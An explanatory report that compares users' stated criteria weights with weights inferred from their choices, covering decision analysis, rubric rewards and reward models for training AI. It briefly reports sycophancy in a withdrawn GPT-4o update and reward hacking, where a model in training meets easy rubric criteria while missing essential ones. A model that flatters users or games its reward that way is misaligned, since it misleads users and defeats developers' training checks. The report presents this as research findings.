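# Should AI systems follow people's stated criteria weights or their overall choices?

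## Stated weights, holistic choices and how they can disagree

People often choose between options that are good in different ways, such as a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one next to it. Others can find out what they care about by asking how much each consideration matters or by looking at which options they pick. Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two methods since at least the early 1970s, and the results often differ. AI assistants now gather both kinds of information from their users. When the two conflict, an assistant meant to serve a user's preferences has to follow one or have a rule for combining them.

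An *attribute*, or criterion, is a property on which options differ and which matters to the person. *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* (Shanteau, 1980) explains the idea with a used car, whose attributes might be styling, mileage and seating capacity. If the buyer cares most about mileage, mileage has the largest weight. *Stated weights* are the numbers a person gives when asked how much each attribute counts. A *holistic choice* is a choice, ranking or overall rating of whole options, without scoring each attribute separately. *Inferred weights* are the weights that best reproduce a person's holistic choices, estimated statistically.

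Shanteau reviewed the rival schools of judgment research and found that they described two different kinds of number as relative importance. Behavioural decision theorists had people rate the importance of each attribute directly. Social judgment theorists showed people a series of complete cars (for example, a 1978 model at $4,000 that did 20 miles to the gallon), took an overall judgment of each, and calculated the weights by regression, a statistical technique for working out how much each of several inputs contributes to an output.

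The regression method is called *policy capturing*, and *self-insight* is how closely a person's stated weights match the weights inferred from their judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, describe self-insight in the older studies as real but partial. They add that people with insight can still show a poor match if they judge inconsistently from one case to the next, or if the analyst measured something other than what they had in mind.

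### The additive value model

Stated and inferred weights are comparable because both fit into the same formula, the *additive value model*. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, present it as the basis of a widely used method for helping organisations choose:

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option, such as a flat, and xᵢ is its level on attribute i, such as a rent of £1,200 a month. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The weight wᵢ is how much attribute i counts. The weights add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Σ means "add up over all the attributes", and v(x) is the option's overall value.

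The formula lets a strength make up for a weakness. Morton and Fasolo illustrate this with five London flats, scored on cost, closeness to work, character and space, with weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.11 and 0.19. The cheapest flat scores 100 on cost and 0 on everything else, and finishes last with 38 points. The winner scores only 50 on cost, but its scores on the other attributes bring its total to 65. A person who dislikes weighing things against each other might well choose the cheapest flat, and Morton and Fasolo report that people deciding without help often use such shortcuts. An analyst who inferred weights from such a person's choices would find nearly all the weight on cost.

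The formula cannot represent attributes that interact. For example, no set of weights can describe a renter who minds a long commute only if the flat is too small to work from home.

A weight also means little without the scores it multiplies. If the flats on a shortlist all have similar rents, moving from the most expensive to the cheapest is a small gain, so the weight on rent should be small, even for someone who always worries about money. Decision analysts therefore often ask for a *swing weight*, which is the importance of moving an attribute from its worst to its best level among the available options. Another technique is *matching*, in which a person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally good ("at what rent would the smaller flat be just as attractive?"). The answer is an explicit trade-off, for example in pounds per square metre.

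### A renter with two sets of weights

Suppose a renter scores flats from 0 to 100 on rent, commute and space, with higher scores for lower rent. When an assistant asks for weights, the renter gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The assistant also has a record of the renter's past choices, and the weights that best reproduce those choices are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two flats are available.

| | Rent | Commute | Space |
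|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A, scores | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Flat B, scores | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Stated weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inferred weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the stated weights, flat A scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 60 points and flat B scores 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 80 = 68, so the assistant should recommend B. With the inferred weights, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 = 75 and B scores 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 80 = 59, so it should recommend A. The margin is also wider, at 16 points instead of 8.

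Flat A leads by 40 points on rent and trails by 40 on each of the other two criteria, so for this pair only the weight on rent matters. A wins whenever that weight is above 0.5. If the renter chooses A, an observer can conclude only that the weight on rent is above 0.5, assuming the formula is right and the renter made no slip. Inferring the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 takes many choices among flats whose scores differ in other patterns.

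The arithmetic doesn't settle which set of weights the assistant should use. Perhaps the renter chose those earlier flats when money was short, and it no longer is. Or perhaps the renter gave weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 just because they sounded reasonable, and will take the cheap flat again and be content with it.

Real clients run into the same kind of clash. Morton and Fasolo describe investment decisions in which managers judge the value of each project, an analyst divides the value by the cost to get a ranking, and the managers then reject the ranking because it seems to favour small projects. Morton and Fasolo suspect the value judgments, because people's ratings tend to rise too slowly with the size of what they are rating, which makes large projects look like poor value. The managers' overall reaction may have been sounder than the ranking, and the weights did not cause the disagreement.

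### Where the two signals enter AI systems

Stated weights appear most plainly in *rubrics*. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader (usually another AI model) uses to score an AI system's output. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a response's score as the sum, over all criteria, of the criterion's weight times the response's score on it, which is the additive value model again. The weights don't have to come from the user. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model states them on somebody's behalf when it writes the rubric, sorts the items into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, and gives each a weight. The full prompt, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), allows weights from 1 to 5 for the first three categories and −1 or −2 for pitfalls.

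The same prompt describes an Essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but a weighted sum can still give a high score to a response that omits it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard calculation, in which the grader marks each criterion as met or not met, adds up the weights of those met, and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has one essential item with weight 5 and five lesser items with weight 3 each. A response that misses the essential item and meets the others still earns 15 points out of 20. The paper warns that an AI system in training can learn to exploit this by meeting easy criteria instead of the critical one.

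Users state preferences through settings. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus that offer More, Default and Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can also write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes as a place to explain what the system should know about them and how they would like it to respond. Most of these settings specify how much of something the user wants, but not how much it counts against other things. A budget is closer to a weight. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, product results depend more on price when a user specifies $30 than when they don't mention price. OpenAI acknowledges on the same help page that what people say can mislead. For example, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes for a user who has said they dislike clowns, even though the user would have been open to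 one.

Developers collect holistic choices mainly by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and recording which one the person judges better. Lambert describes scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", but training commonly reduces the answer to a win or loss. Developers also collect ratings of single responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and data on behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns among the data the company checks when it tests a new version on a small number of users. In April 2025, OpenAI also used thumbs data as a training signal in an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

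AI systems usually learn from people's comparisons through a *reward model*, which scores the system's outputs. Developers typically build one by modifying a language model to produce a single number for a prompt and a response. They then train it on a large set of comparisons until the response that people preferred tends to get the higher number. The difference between two scores translates into a probability that a person would prefer the first response. No difference means 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 means about 88 per cent. When the AI system is trained, it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

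Nobody writes down a weight in this process. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that weights are still there in a sense, because the method typically assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of features inside the model. There may be thousands of these features, and unlike the renter's rent, commute and space, they have no names.

Some products collect both signals. The shopping tool described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) opens with questions about the user's budget and the features they care about. It then shows products, which the user can mark "More like this" or "Not interested". A shopper who puts quietness first but keeps marking powerful, noisy vacuum cleaners "More like this" is in the same position as the renter.

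Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. Of the measured text features, length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. This association, found with models from late 2023, can't establish that length itself raised the ratings. People also found longer answers more factual and informative, and the survey did ask about those attributes.

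### Hypothetical choices and other people's weights

Economists commonly use "stated preference" for what people say they would choose and "revealed preference" for what they actually choose with their own money at stake. This distinction is separate from the one between stated weights and holistic choices. A renter who picks between two imaginary flats in a questionnaire makes a holistic choice that is only hypothetical, while a renter who gives weights to an agent authorised to sign the lease states weights that have real consequences. Chen and colleagues mention the well-known gap between what people say about privacy and what they do about it. Such a gap can arise because people go from general attitudes to particular cases, from talk to action, or both, so it is weak evidence on whether weights are less trustworthy than choices.

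Disagreement between people is also a separate matter. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised AI reasoning, gives the example of two users who want a medical explanation and who both care about empathy and technical jargon, but in different proportions. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a line of research arguing that one reward function for everybody cannot capture such differences. The renter's problem, by contrast, can arise within a single person. In practice the two problems get mixed up, because a reward model trained on many people's comparisons contains something like the inferred weights of the whole group. When its scores conflict with one user's stated weights, those weights may conflict with the user's own choices or only with other people's.

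### Four answers and five questions of fact

There are four main answers to what an AI system should do when a person's stated weights and choices conflict:

- Follow the stated weights, and treat choices that depart from them as errors.
- Follow the choices, and treat the stated weights as an unreliable account of them.
- Treat both as imperfect evidence of one underlying preference, and estimate that preference from the two together.
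- Show the person the conflict and have them revise their weights, their choices or both before the system acts, a procedure known as *reconciliation*.

People who hold these views differ partly about autonomy and about what a preference is. But they also differ about facts, and five questions do most of the dividing:

- Do stated weights mean what a scoring formula takes them to mean?
- Do choices distort what people care about, for instance because of how the options look side by side?
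- Do people know what drives their choices?
- Do AI models apply the weights they are given?
- When does the disagreement change which option wins, as it does with flats A and B?

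## The case for following stated weights

The argument for following stated weights comes mainly from *prescriptive* decision analysis, which aims to help people decide better than they would unaided. Its practitioners have little reason to trust a client's first choice, because clients tend to seek help when they are stuck. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips draws on more than fifty years of advising organisations to argue that such clients often have ill-formed preferences or none, sometimes because they have too many options and sometimes because they have no guidance on what to trade off against what. A renter who picks flat A in a hurry may therefore reveal very little about their preferences, since they may not yet have worked out how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth.

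The practice is based on a theory of trade-offs from 1976, when Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa showed that a formula can represent the trade-offs implied by a rational person's preferences. Real people are often not rational in that sense, but Phillips argues that the theory still supplies the parts of a usable model, such as objectives, criteria, options and trade-offs. The client judges each part separately and the formula combines the judgments, so nobody has to weigh everything at once.

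### Weights as considered judgments

The first advantage of stated weights is that people can think about them before anything depends on them. Phillips describes Robb Wilmot, the head of Britain's largest computer company in the early 1980s, who had £200 million to spend on alternatives to mainframes. Wilmot's team built a model, and a few days later he went through it again, changing one judgment at a time to see how the result changed, until he announced that he knew what to do. He said this let him "try out the future" before he had to live it.

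Weights also apply to options that nobody has seen yet. An assistant that knows the renter's trade-offs can score tomorrow's listings. Inferred weights can do this too, but only as far as the earlier choices revealed them. If all the flats the renter has ever considered were about half an hour from work, the record of choices contains almost nothing about commuting, whereas the renter can still answer a question about it. (Stated weights have a limit of their own here. A swing weight that the renter set for rents between £1,000 and £1,400 needs resetting if the next batch runs up to £2,500.)

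Other people can inspect a stated weight and argue with it. In one of Phillips's cases, the board of a British manufacturer had refused for 11 months to redesign its best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user. The managing director then showed the board an explicit model that favoured the redesign. Directors disputed several figures, changed them and recalculated on the spot. The old design came out ahead only if they made three particular changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the redesign at that meeting without agreeing on every number. Those figures were probabilities and sums of money, but the same test, called *sensitivity analysis*, also works on weights. Only the weight on rent separates flats A and B, so the assistant need only ask whether rent matters more to the renter than commute and space combined. If the answer is no, the exact weights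 make no difference to this decision.

Finally, a weight set in advance can't depend on which flats the website shows side by side. Keeney urged analysts to start with a client's objectives and only then look for options. The wording of a question about weights can also distort the answer, so this advantage holds only for weights elicited well.

None of this quite amounts to a rule that the weights should win. Phillips doesn't ask clients to obey the model, and when Wilmot disliked a result, he undid the change that had produced it. The stricter rule also requires assuming that a choice which still departs from the weights after careful reflection is more likely to be a mistake than a correction. That is plausible for a tired renter scrolling through listings, but less so for one who has visited both flats.

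### Car buyers who wrote down their rules

A critic might say that people can't describe what they want well enough for anyone to act on it. Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, tested this in a setting close to instructing an AI assistant. They asked 204 students at a US university to write an email telling an agent how to pick a car for them. The students could state their rules in any form. The cars varied in 11 respects, including brand (20 options), body type (seven options), fuel economy, crash rating and price.

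Each student also did two other tasks, and the researchers randomised the order of all three. In one, the student looked at 30 complete cars and marked those worth considering. The researchers fitted an additive model to these holistic judgments, a technique marketing researchers call *decomposition*. The other task was Casemap, an established questionnaire in which people mark unacceptable features, rate how much they like the rest, and rate each attribute's importance against the most important one. Of the three tasks, Casemap is the closest to stated weights as this report defines them. About a week later, the students marked which of 30 new cars they would consider, and the researchers measured how well each method predicted those marks.

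Ding and colleagues wanted the students to have a reason to answer carefully. They told them that one student, drawn at random, would pick two of twenty envelopes, and that if both held a winning card the student would get $40,000 towards a car, with any change in cash. The student's own answers in one of the tasks would determine which car. The researchers bought insurance to cover the prize. (The student found one winning card and took home $200.)

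The results below use a scale on which random guessing scores 0 per cent and perfect prediction scores 100.

| Method | All students | Students who did another task first | Students who did this task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in an email | 13.6 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| Casemap questionnaire | 7.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Additive model fitted to 30 judgments | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The emails predicted best overall, by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that people can tell an agent what they want, at least when a product is so complicated that 30 examples cover very few of the possibilities. A standard experimental design for these cars would have needed 25,600 examples. In a companion study of mobile phones, which had fewer features, 143 people in Hong Kong wrote similar emails, and these predicted about as well as the best model fitted to their judgments.

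But the emails won without using weights. Two coders listed the features in each email that ruled a car out and those the writer preferred, and deliberately left out statements about how much one attribute mattered compared with another. Casemap, which did use importance ratings, scored only slightly above the additive model. This suggests that the emails did well because people could state must-haves in their own words. In the phone study, 78 per cent of the emails mixed must-haves with preferences that could offset each other. A weighted sum can't easily express the requirements of one writer, who would accept only silver or black phones made by Sony Ericsson or Nokia, with a camera of at least two megapixels.

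Holistic judgment also contributed to the emails' success. When students wrote the email first, its lead was too small to be statistically significant. Students who had already worked through Casemap or the 30 cars wrote much better rules, perhaps because the exercise had shown them what they cared about. The researchers also used the 30 judgments to estimate how many cars each student would consider. Because the study tested the rules against the students' own later judgments, it can't show that a written rule is right when a judgment contradicts it. It is still evidence against the claim that stated rules poorly describe what people go on to choose.

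### Rubrics as rewards

A model trained on rubrics is the closest thing in AI development to an agent with written instructions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a language model uses a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question. A grader can check each criterion without outside knowledge. The finished datasets average 7.5 criteria per question.

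One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe starting dose is about 150. The rubric has two Essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three Important ones, one Optional one and one Pitfall. In their main comparison, Gunjal and colleagues fixed the weights at 1.0 for each Essential criterion, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall, and worded the Pitfalls so that a response earned the weight by avoiding the mistake. The reward is again the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 5.2. A response that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose earns 4.2 ÷ 5.2, or 0.81.

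Training works as it does with a reward model, except that the scores come from the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each response against the criteria. They ran 300 training steps on each of two datasets, one medical and one scientific, with about 20,000 questions each.

They called this weighted sum *explicit aggregation* and compared it with *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. They also trained models on ratings the judge gave without a rubric. The table gives the trained models' scores, in per cent, on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

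| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| One rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| One rating in view of the rubric, by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| One rating in view of the rubric, by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

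The single rating made with the rubric in view beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons. The medical results deserve more trust than the science results, which varied by two to five points between runs. They also count more against the weighted sum, because it lost on HealthBench, which itself awards weighted points for meeting criteria.

### Where the weighted sum falls short

This result supports stating the criteria but counts against fixing their weights. The judge's medical ratings were a much better guide for training when it could see a rubric. Results were worse when a fixed weighted sum replaced the judge's discretion in combining the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues concluded that a judge can adapt the balance between criteria to each question, although they granted that the sum gives more transparency and control.

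The weights seem to have made little difference even as advice to the judge. In a further experiment with single ratings, a model trained on rubrics without weights scored 37.6 per cent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 per cent with weights. Cutting the rubrics down to the Essential criteria lowered the score to 35.6 per cent, so including the less important criteria helped even without weights.

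More recent work shows that a weighted sum can reward length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes training a much larger medical model with both kinds of reward. Training with the weighted sum gave higher ordinary HealthBench scores, 56.2 to 50.5 on the hard questions and 68.3 to 64.1 on the professional ones, but the answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, the single rating did better, 31.9 to 3.8 on the hard questions and 53.5 to 44.6 on the professional ones. The team, which chose the single rating, tentatively suggests that a judge giving one rating stops raising it at some point, while a sum keeps rising with every further criterion a response covers.

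A defender of weights can fairly answer that training on the weighted sum produced responses that followed the rubric. By the end of training, they met 90 per cent of the positive criteria, compared with 73 per cent under the single rating. On this view, if brevity matters, the rubric should have given it enough weight.

There is also an informal theoretical argument for scoring criteria separately, given in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026). When a judge compresses a rubric of K equally important criteria into one verdict, a difference on any one criterion changes the verdict by only 1/K of its size and is mixed with the differences on all the others. The training signal for that criterion then shrinks roughly as 1/K², so with ten criteria it would fall to about a hundredth. A model weak only in originality would therefore get very little guidance on it. The proposed remedy is to compare responses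 on one criterion at a time, without relying on a fixed sum over all of them.

### Badly set weights

A defender of stated weights can reply that Gunjal and colleagues chose theirs badly. They used the same four numbers for 40,000 questions, and nobody considered whether an Important criterion was worth 0.7 of an Essential one in any particular case. A decision analyst would expect little from such weights and would not conclude that stated weights in general are useless.

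A criterion can also affect the total more or less than its weight suggests. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. If such a judge scores one criterion 0.95 when a response meets it and 0.05 when it doesn't, but scores another 0.6 when met and 0.4 when not, then with equal weights the first moves the total 4.5 times as much as the second, even though the judge correctly tells good from bad on both. This can't explain the result in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the verdicts were yes or no.

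In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test the reply directly. They set weights using a method from decision analysis that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. It became the core of the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used technique. They show a language model two criteria at a time and ask which matters more for the question at hand, rather than asking for a full set of weights. They ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a criterion as more important only if both answers agree. They then translate each such result into a fixed ratio between the two weights.

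Suppose the ratio is 2, and the model rates rent as more important than both commute and space, and rates those two as equal. The weights are then 0.5 for rent and 0.25 each for commute and space. With more criteria, the comparisons are rarely this consistent, so the method uses a standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) to find weights that fit them as a whole. It also measures how inconsistent the comparisons are. If the model ranks rent above commute, commute above space and space above rent, no weights can reproduce all three comparisons, and the model has to redo them.

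Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of paired responses in which the better response was already known. They changed only the weights, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same. Averaged over the six sets, equal weights picked the better response 73.0 per cent of the time. Asking the model for numerical weights gave 73.2 per cent, barely better, and did worse than equal weights on two sets. The category labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* gave 74.5 per cent and the pairwise comparisons 75.7. When the researchers asked for all the comparisons in a single query, accuracy fell on every set. Much of the benefit therefore came from asking for one comparison at a time.

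The pairwise weights also produced better rewards for training. Training with equal weights raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, from 16.7 to 19.1 per cent, while training with the pairwise weights raised it to 23.5 per cent. These win rates are corrected for answer length, so the gain didn't come from longer answers. Two larger models also improved, but by less.

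The reply is partly right, because how one asks for weights matters and poor weights reduce accuracy. But the effect is modest, and other work suggests that it can vanish. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) took expert-written criteria, had a language model rate the importance of each from 1 to 5, and then tried three more elaborate ways of combining the verdicts. With one judge, all three did slightly worse than the simple weighted sum. With another, the best gained 0.3 of a percentage point. They didn't try pairwise comparisons, and their starting point already had weights, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that most of the available gain comes from having sensible weights at all.

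Yang and colleagues did not include a judge that gives one overall rating after seeing the rubric, the method that beat the weighted sum in 2025, so we can't tell from their results whether well-set weights would have reversed that outcome. Their weights also came from a language model's judgment of what matters, and no user took part. A renter could use the same procedure to weight three criteria with three comparisons, but ten criteria would take 45.

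Better weights also don't stop a response from making up for a missed essential item with less important ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then scored it on physician-written criteria that had not been used in training. The score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after it. Changing the weights did not prevent the fall, and neither did making the answers 42 per cent shorter. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss. Sorting the same criteria into groups, and giving credit for a group only when the response met every criterion in it, recovered a third. This grouping still follows the stated criteria exactly, but treats them more as the phone buyers treated theirs, as conditions that a good camera or a low price could not make up for.

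## The case for following choices

People choose between whole options every day, but few assign weights to criteria outside a questionnaire. A renter choosing a flat can consider its rent, commute, smell of damp and noisy neighbours, even if a questionnaire would list only some of these. In the PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, for instance, length was the text feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had left it out.

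Choices can also follow rules that no weighted sum can express. For example, a renter may mind a long commute only when the flat is too small to work from home. An analyst who fits a weighted sum to those choices will miss the rule, so following choices has this advantage only if the statistical model can represent such rules.

People also find it easier to choose between options than to specify what they want. According to Lambert, a core reason comparison data work so well in AI training is that people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. Someone who can't say what makes a condolence letter good may still recognise the better of two drafts.

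### Revealed preference

Economists have systematically inferred preferences from choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the theory starts from the idea that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another is cheaper reveals a preference for the first. If the same shopper later buys the second basket when the first is cheaper, the two purchases contradict each other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out both this contradiction and longer cycles, such as preferring the first basket to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

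In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a shopper's purchases contain no such circle, then some continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of goods explains all of them. (A utility function assigns higher numbers to options the person likes more.) An analyst can run the test on a list of prices and purchases without asking the shopper anything. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the function is additive or that it is the only one that fits.

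Consistency alone doesn't show that a choice is good for the person who makes it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by the economist Douglas Bernheim, sets out the premises that standard welfare economics adds: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern those judgments, and people choose in order to benefit themselves. An economist who accepts these premises can learn whether someone is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which they would choose. Bernheim defends the first premise on the grounds that people's lives are their own and only they know how they feel.

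Bernheim rejects the idea of stable preferences. He thinks people often form an overall judgment only when they need one, and that the weight they give to each consideration can vary with the context. He still defers to choices unless they rest on a misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and she would rather have the apples in the red box. Bernheim would therefore defer to her taste in fruit rather than her choice of box. When well-informed choices conflict, he accepts a partial answer. If Norma will sometimes pay only $3 for an object and sometimes as much as $5, he concludes that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

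This suggests that an AI assistant may override the renter's choice of flat A if the renter mistakenly thought the rent included bills, but not merely because A conflicts with the renter's stated weights. That conflict isn't evidence of a mistake, because the renter also had to construct the weights when the assistant asked for them.

### How comparisons become weights

Real people are not perfectly consistent, so a method for inferring weights has to allow for slips. The most common one in AI is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every option i a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that a person picks i over j is

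P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An option with strength 4 therefore beats an option with strength 1 in four comparisons out of five. Analysts usually replace each strength with a score r, where p = eʳ, because a score can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

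To estimate weights, an analyst assumes that r is the option's value in the additive model multiplied by a number b, which describes how closely the person's choices follow those values. If b is 0.1 in the example of flats A and B, the renter's inferred weights put A ahead by 16 points, so the probability of choosing A is 83 per cent. That probability falls to 31 per cent under the stated weights, which put A behind by 8 points.

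Suppose the renter sees ten pairs like this one and picks the A-type flat eight times. The *likelihood* of a set of weights is the probability it gives to the choices the person actually made. For the inferred weights, this is 0.83⁸ × 0.17², or about 0.0065. For the stated weights, it is about 0.00004, so the observed choices are roughly 160 times as probable under the inferred weights. A computer searches for the weights with the highest likelihood.

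*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applies the idea to training AI agents. If the answers contain no errors, its method uses a linear program (a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints) to find weights that agree with every comparison. Otherwise, it fits a Bradley–Terry model with a linear score.

A preference reward model makes the same kind of estimate in many more dimensions, since its score may combine thousands of features inside a language model. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty on each comparison, which Lambert gives as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Minimizing the total penalty is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the observed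 choices.

Training typically adjusts these features along with their weights, and nobody picks the features in advance. The score can therefore reflect interactions, for example that headings improve a long answer but spoil a short one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces current methods of training language models on comparisons back to the choice model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974.

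### Disaggregating the choices of car buyers

Decision analysts have their own version, called *preference disaggregation*, in which they infer a person's value functions and weights from the person's overall judgments. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando tried it on 128 potential car buyers in Portugal in *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*. Each person answered 14 questions, each time choosing one of three vehicles described by purchase price, range, fuel cost per 100 kilometres and carbon dioxide emissions. Each answer showed that the person preferred the chosen vehicle to the other two, so each person supplied 28 comparisons.

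The method divides each attribute's scale into segments and treats the value a vehicle gains over each segment as an unknown. No segment can have negative value, and a vehicle that is best on every attribute must score 1. An attribute's weight is the value gained over its whole scale. In each comparison, the chosen vehicle should score at least 0.001 more than the rejected one, and an error term covers any shortfall. A linear program then finds the segment values that minimize the total error. If the total error is zero, an additive model can reproduce all 14 choices.

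Dias and colleagues excluded eight people who chose a vehicle that was worse than another on offer in at least one respect and better in none, judging that they had probably answered at random or misread the attributes. An additive model could exactly reproduce the choices of only 43 of the other 120 (35.8 per cent). But its errors were mostly small, totalling no more than 0.005 for 92.5 per cent of people.

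Most of the misfits were contradictions, in which someone preferred one vehicle to another in one question and reversed that preference in a different question. Fifteen per cent reversed themselves on the same pair, choosing a €27,000 car over a €24,000 one when the third option was much more expensive, but choosing the €24,000 car when the €27,000 car was the most expensive of the three. This is one of several ways the options on display can affect a choice.

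Only nine people (7.5 per cent) departed from the additive model in a way that a simple contradiction couldn't explain. This weakens the argument that weighted sums miss a great deal, at least for simple products with four attributes. But flexible value functions can fit 14 choices fairly easily, so some interactions may have gone unnoticed.

The researchers then compared the inferred functions with the results of a detailed elicitation. After the 14 questions, trained interviewers helped each person build a value function for each attribute and asked trade-off questions to set the weights. They showed the person the resulting ranking of six realistic vehicles and let the person change the order. The functions inferred from choices reproduced the whole ranking for only three to five people, depending on the version of the method.

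They did better at predicting the group's favourite, the hybrid, which came first in 36 per cent of people's rankings, more than any other vehicle. The average of the basic inferred functions put the diesel first, but a refined method put the hybrid first. Among the functions that fit a person's choices equally well, this method picks one that avoids giving little or no value to any part of an attribute's scale. It also roughly halved the average error against people's final rankings.

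Ranking all six vehicles correctly is a hard test because there are 720 possible orders. A supporter of following choices could also object to using the final rankings as the benchmark, since they came from stated trade-offs and nobody in the study bought a car. A mismatch with those rankings therefore can't show which method was wrong. The inferred functions did suggest that range matters more to buyers than a similar group had said in an earlier survey.

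### What materials scientists saw in band diagrams

The case for following choices is stronger if people share a standard that an explicit formula misses. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) tested this with researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics. The electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which physicists plot as curves called bands. Materials with a nearly flat band can have unusual magnetic or superconducting properties. The researchers had a formula for finding these materials, the bandwidth score. It uses the band whose energy varies least among those that stay close to a reference energy, the Fermi level, over at least half of the plot.

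Ten experts compared the same 200 pairs of band diagrams. The majority agreed with the score on 83 per cent of the pairs for which both gave a clear answer. The experts tended to depart from the score on the same diagrams, more than they would have if their departures were independent mistakes. If two experts were trying to apply the score and each independently slipped on 20 per cent of pairs, they would disagree with each other on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent. Okabe and colleagues did this calculation for all 45 pairings of experts, using each expert's actual rate of departure from the score. In 44 of the 45, the two experts disagreed less often than predicted.

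This count is weak evidence by itself, because some comparisons are hard for everybody and even independent mistakes are likely to fall on the same pairs. Okabe and colleagues simulated experts who found some pairs harder than others but shared no standard besides the score, and 4 to 9 per cent of the simulations produced a count of 44. The gap between predicted and actual disagreement is more convincing. When comparisons were grouped by how far apart the two scores were, the real experts' disagreement was 7.5 percentage points below the prediction. The simulated gap averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5 in 400 runs.

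Mislabelled answers don't explain the result either. In a larger set of 3,504 votes, 21 per cent went against the score, but only about 5 per cent were estimated to be mistaken.

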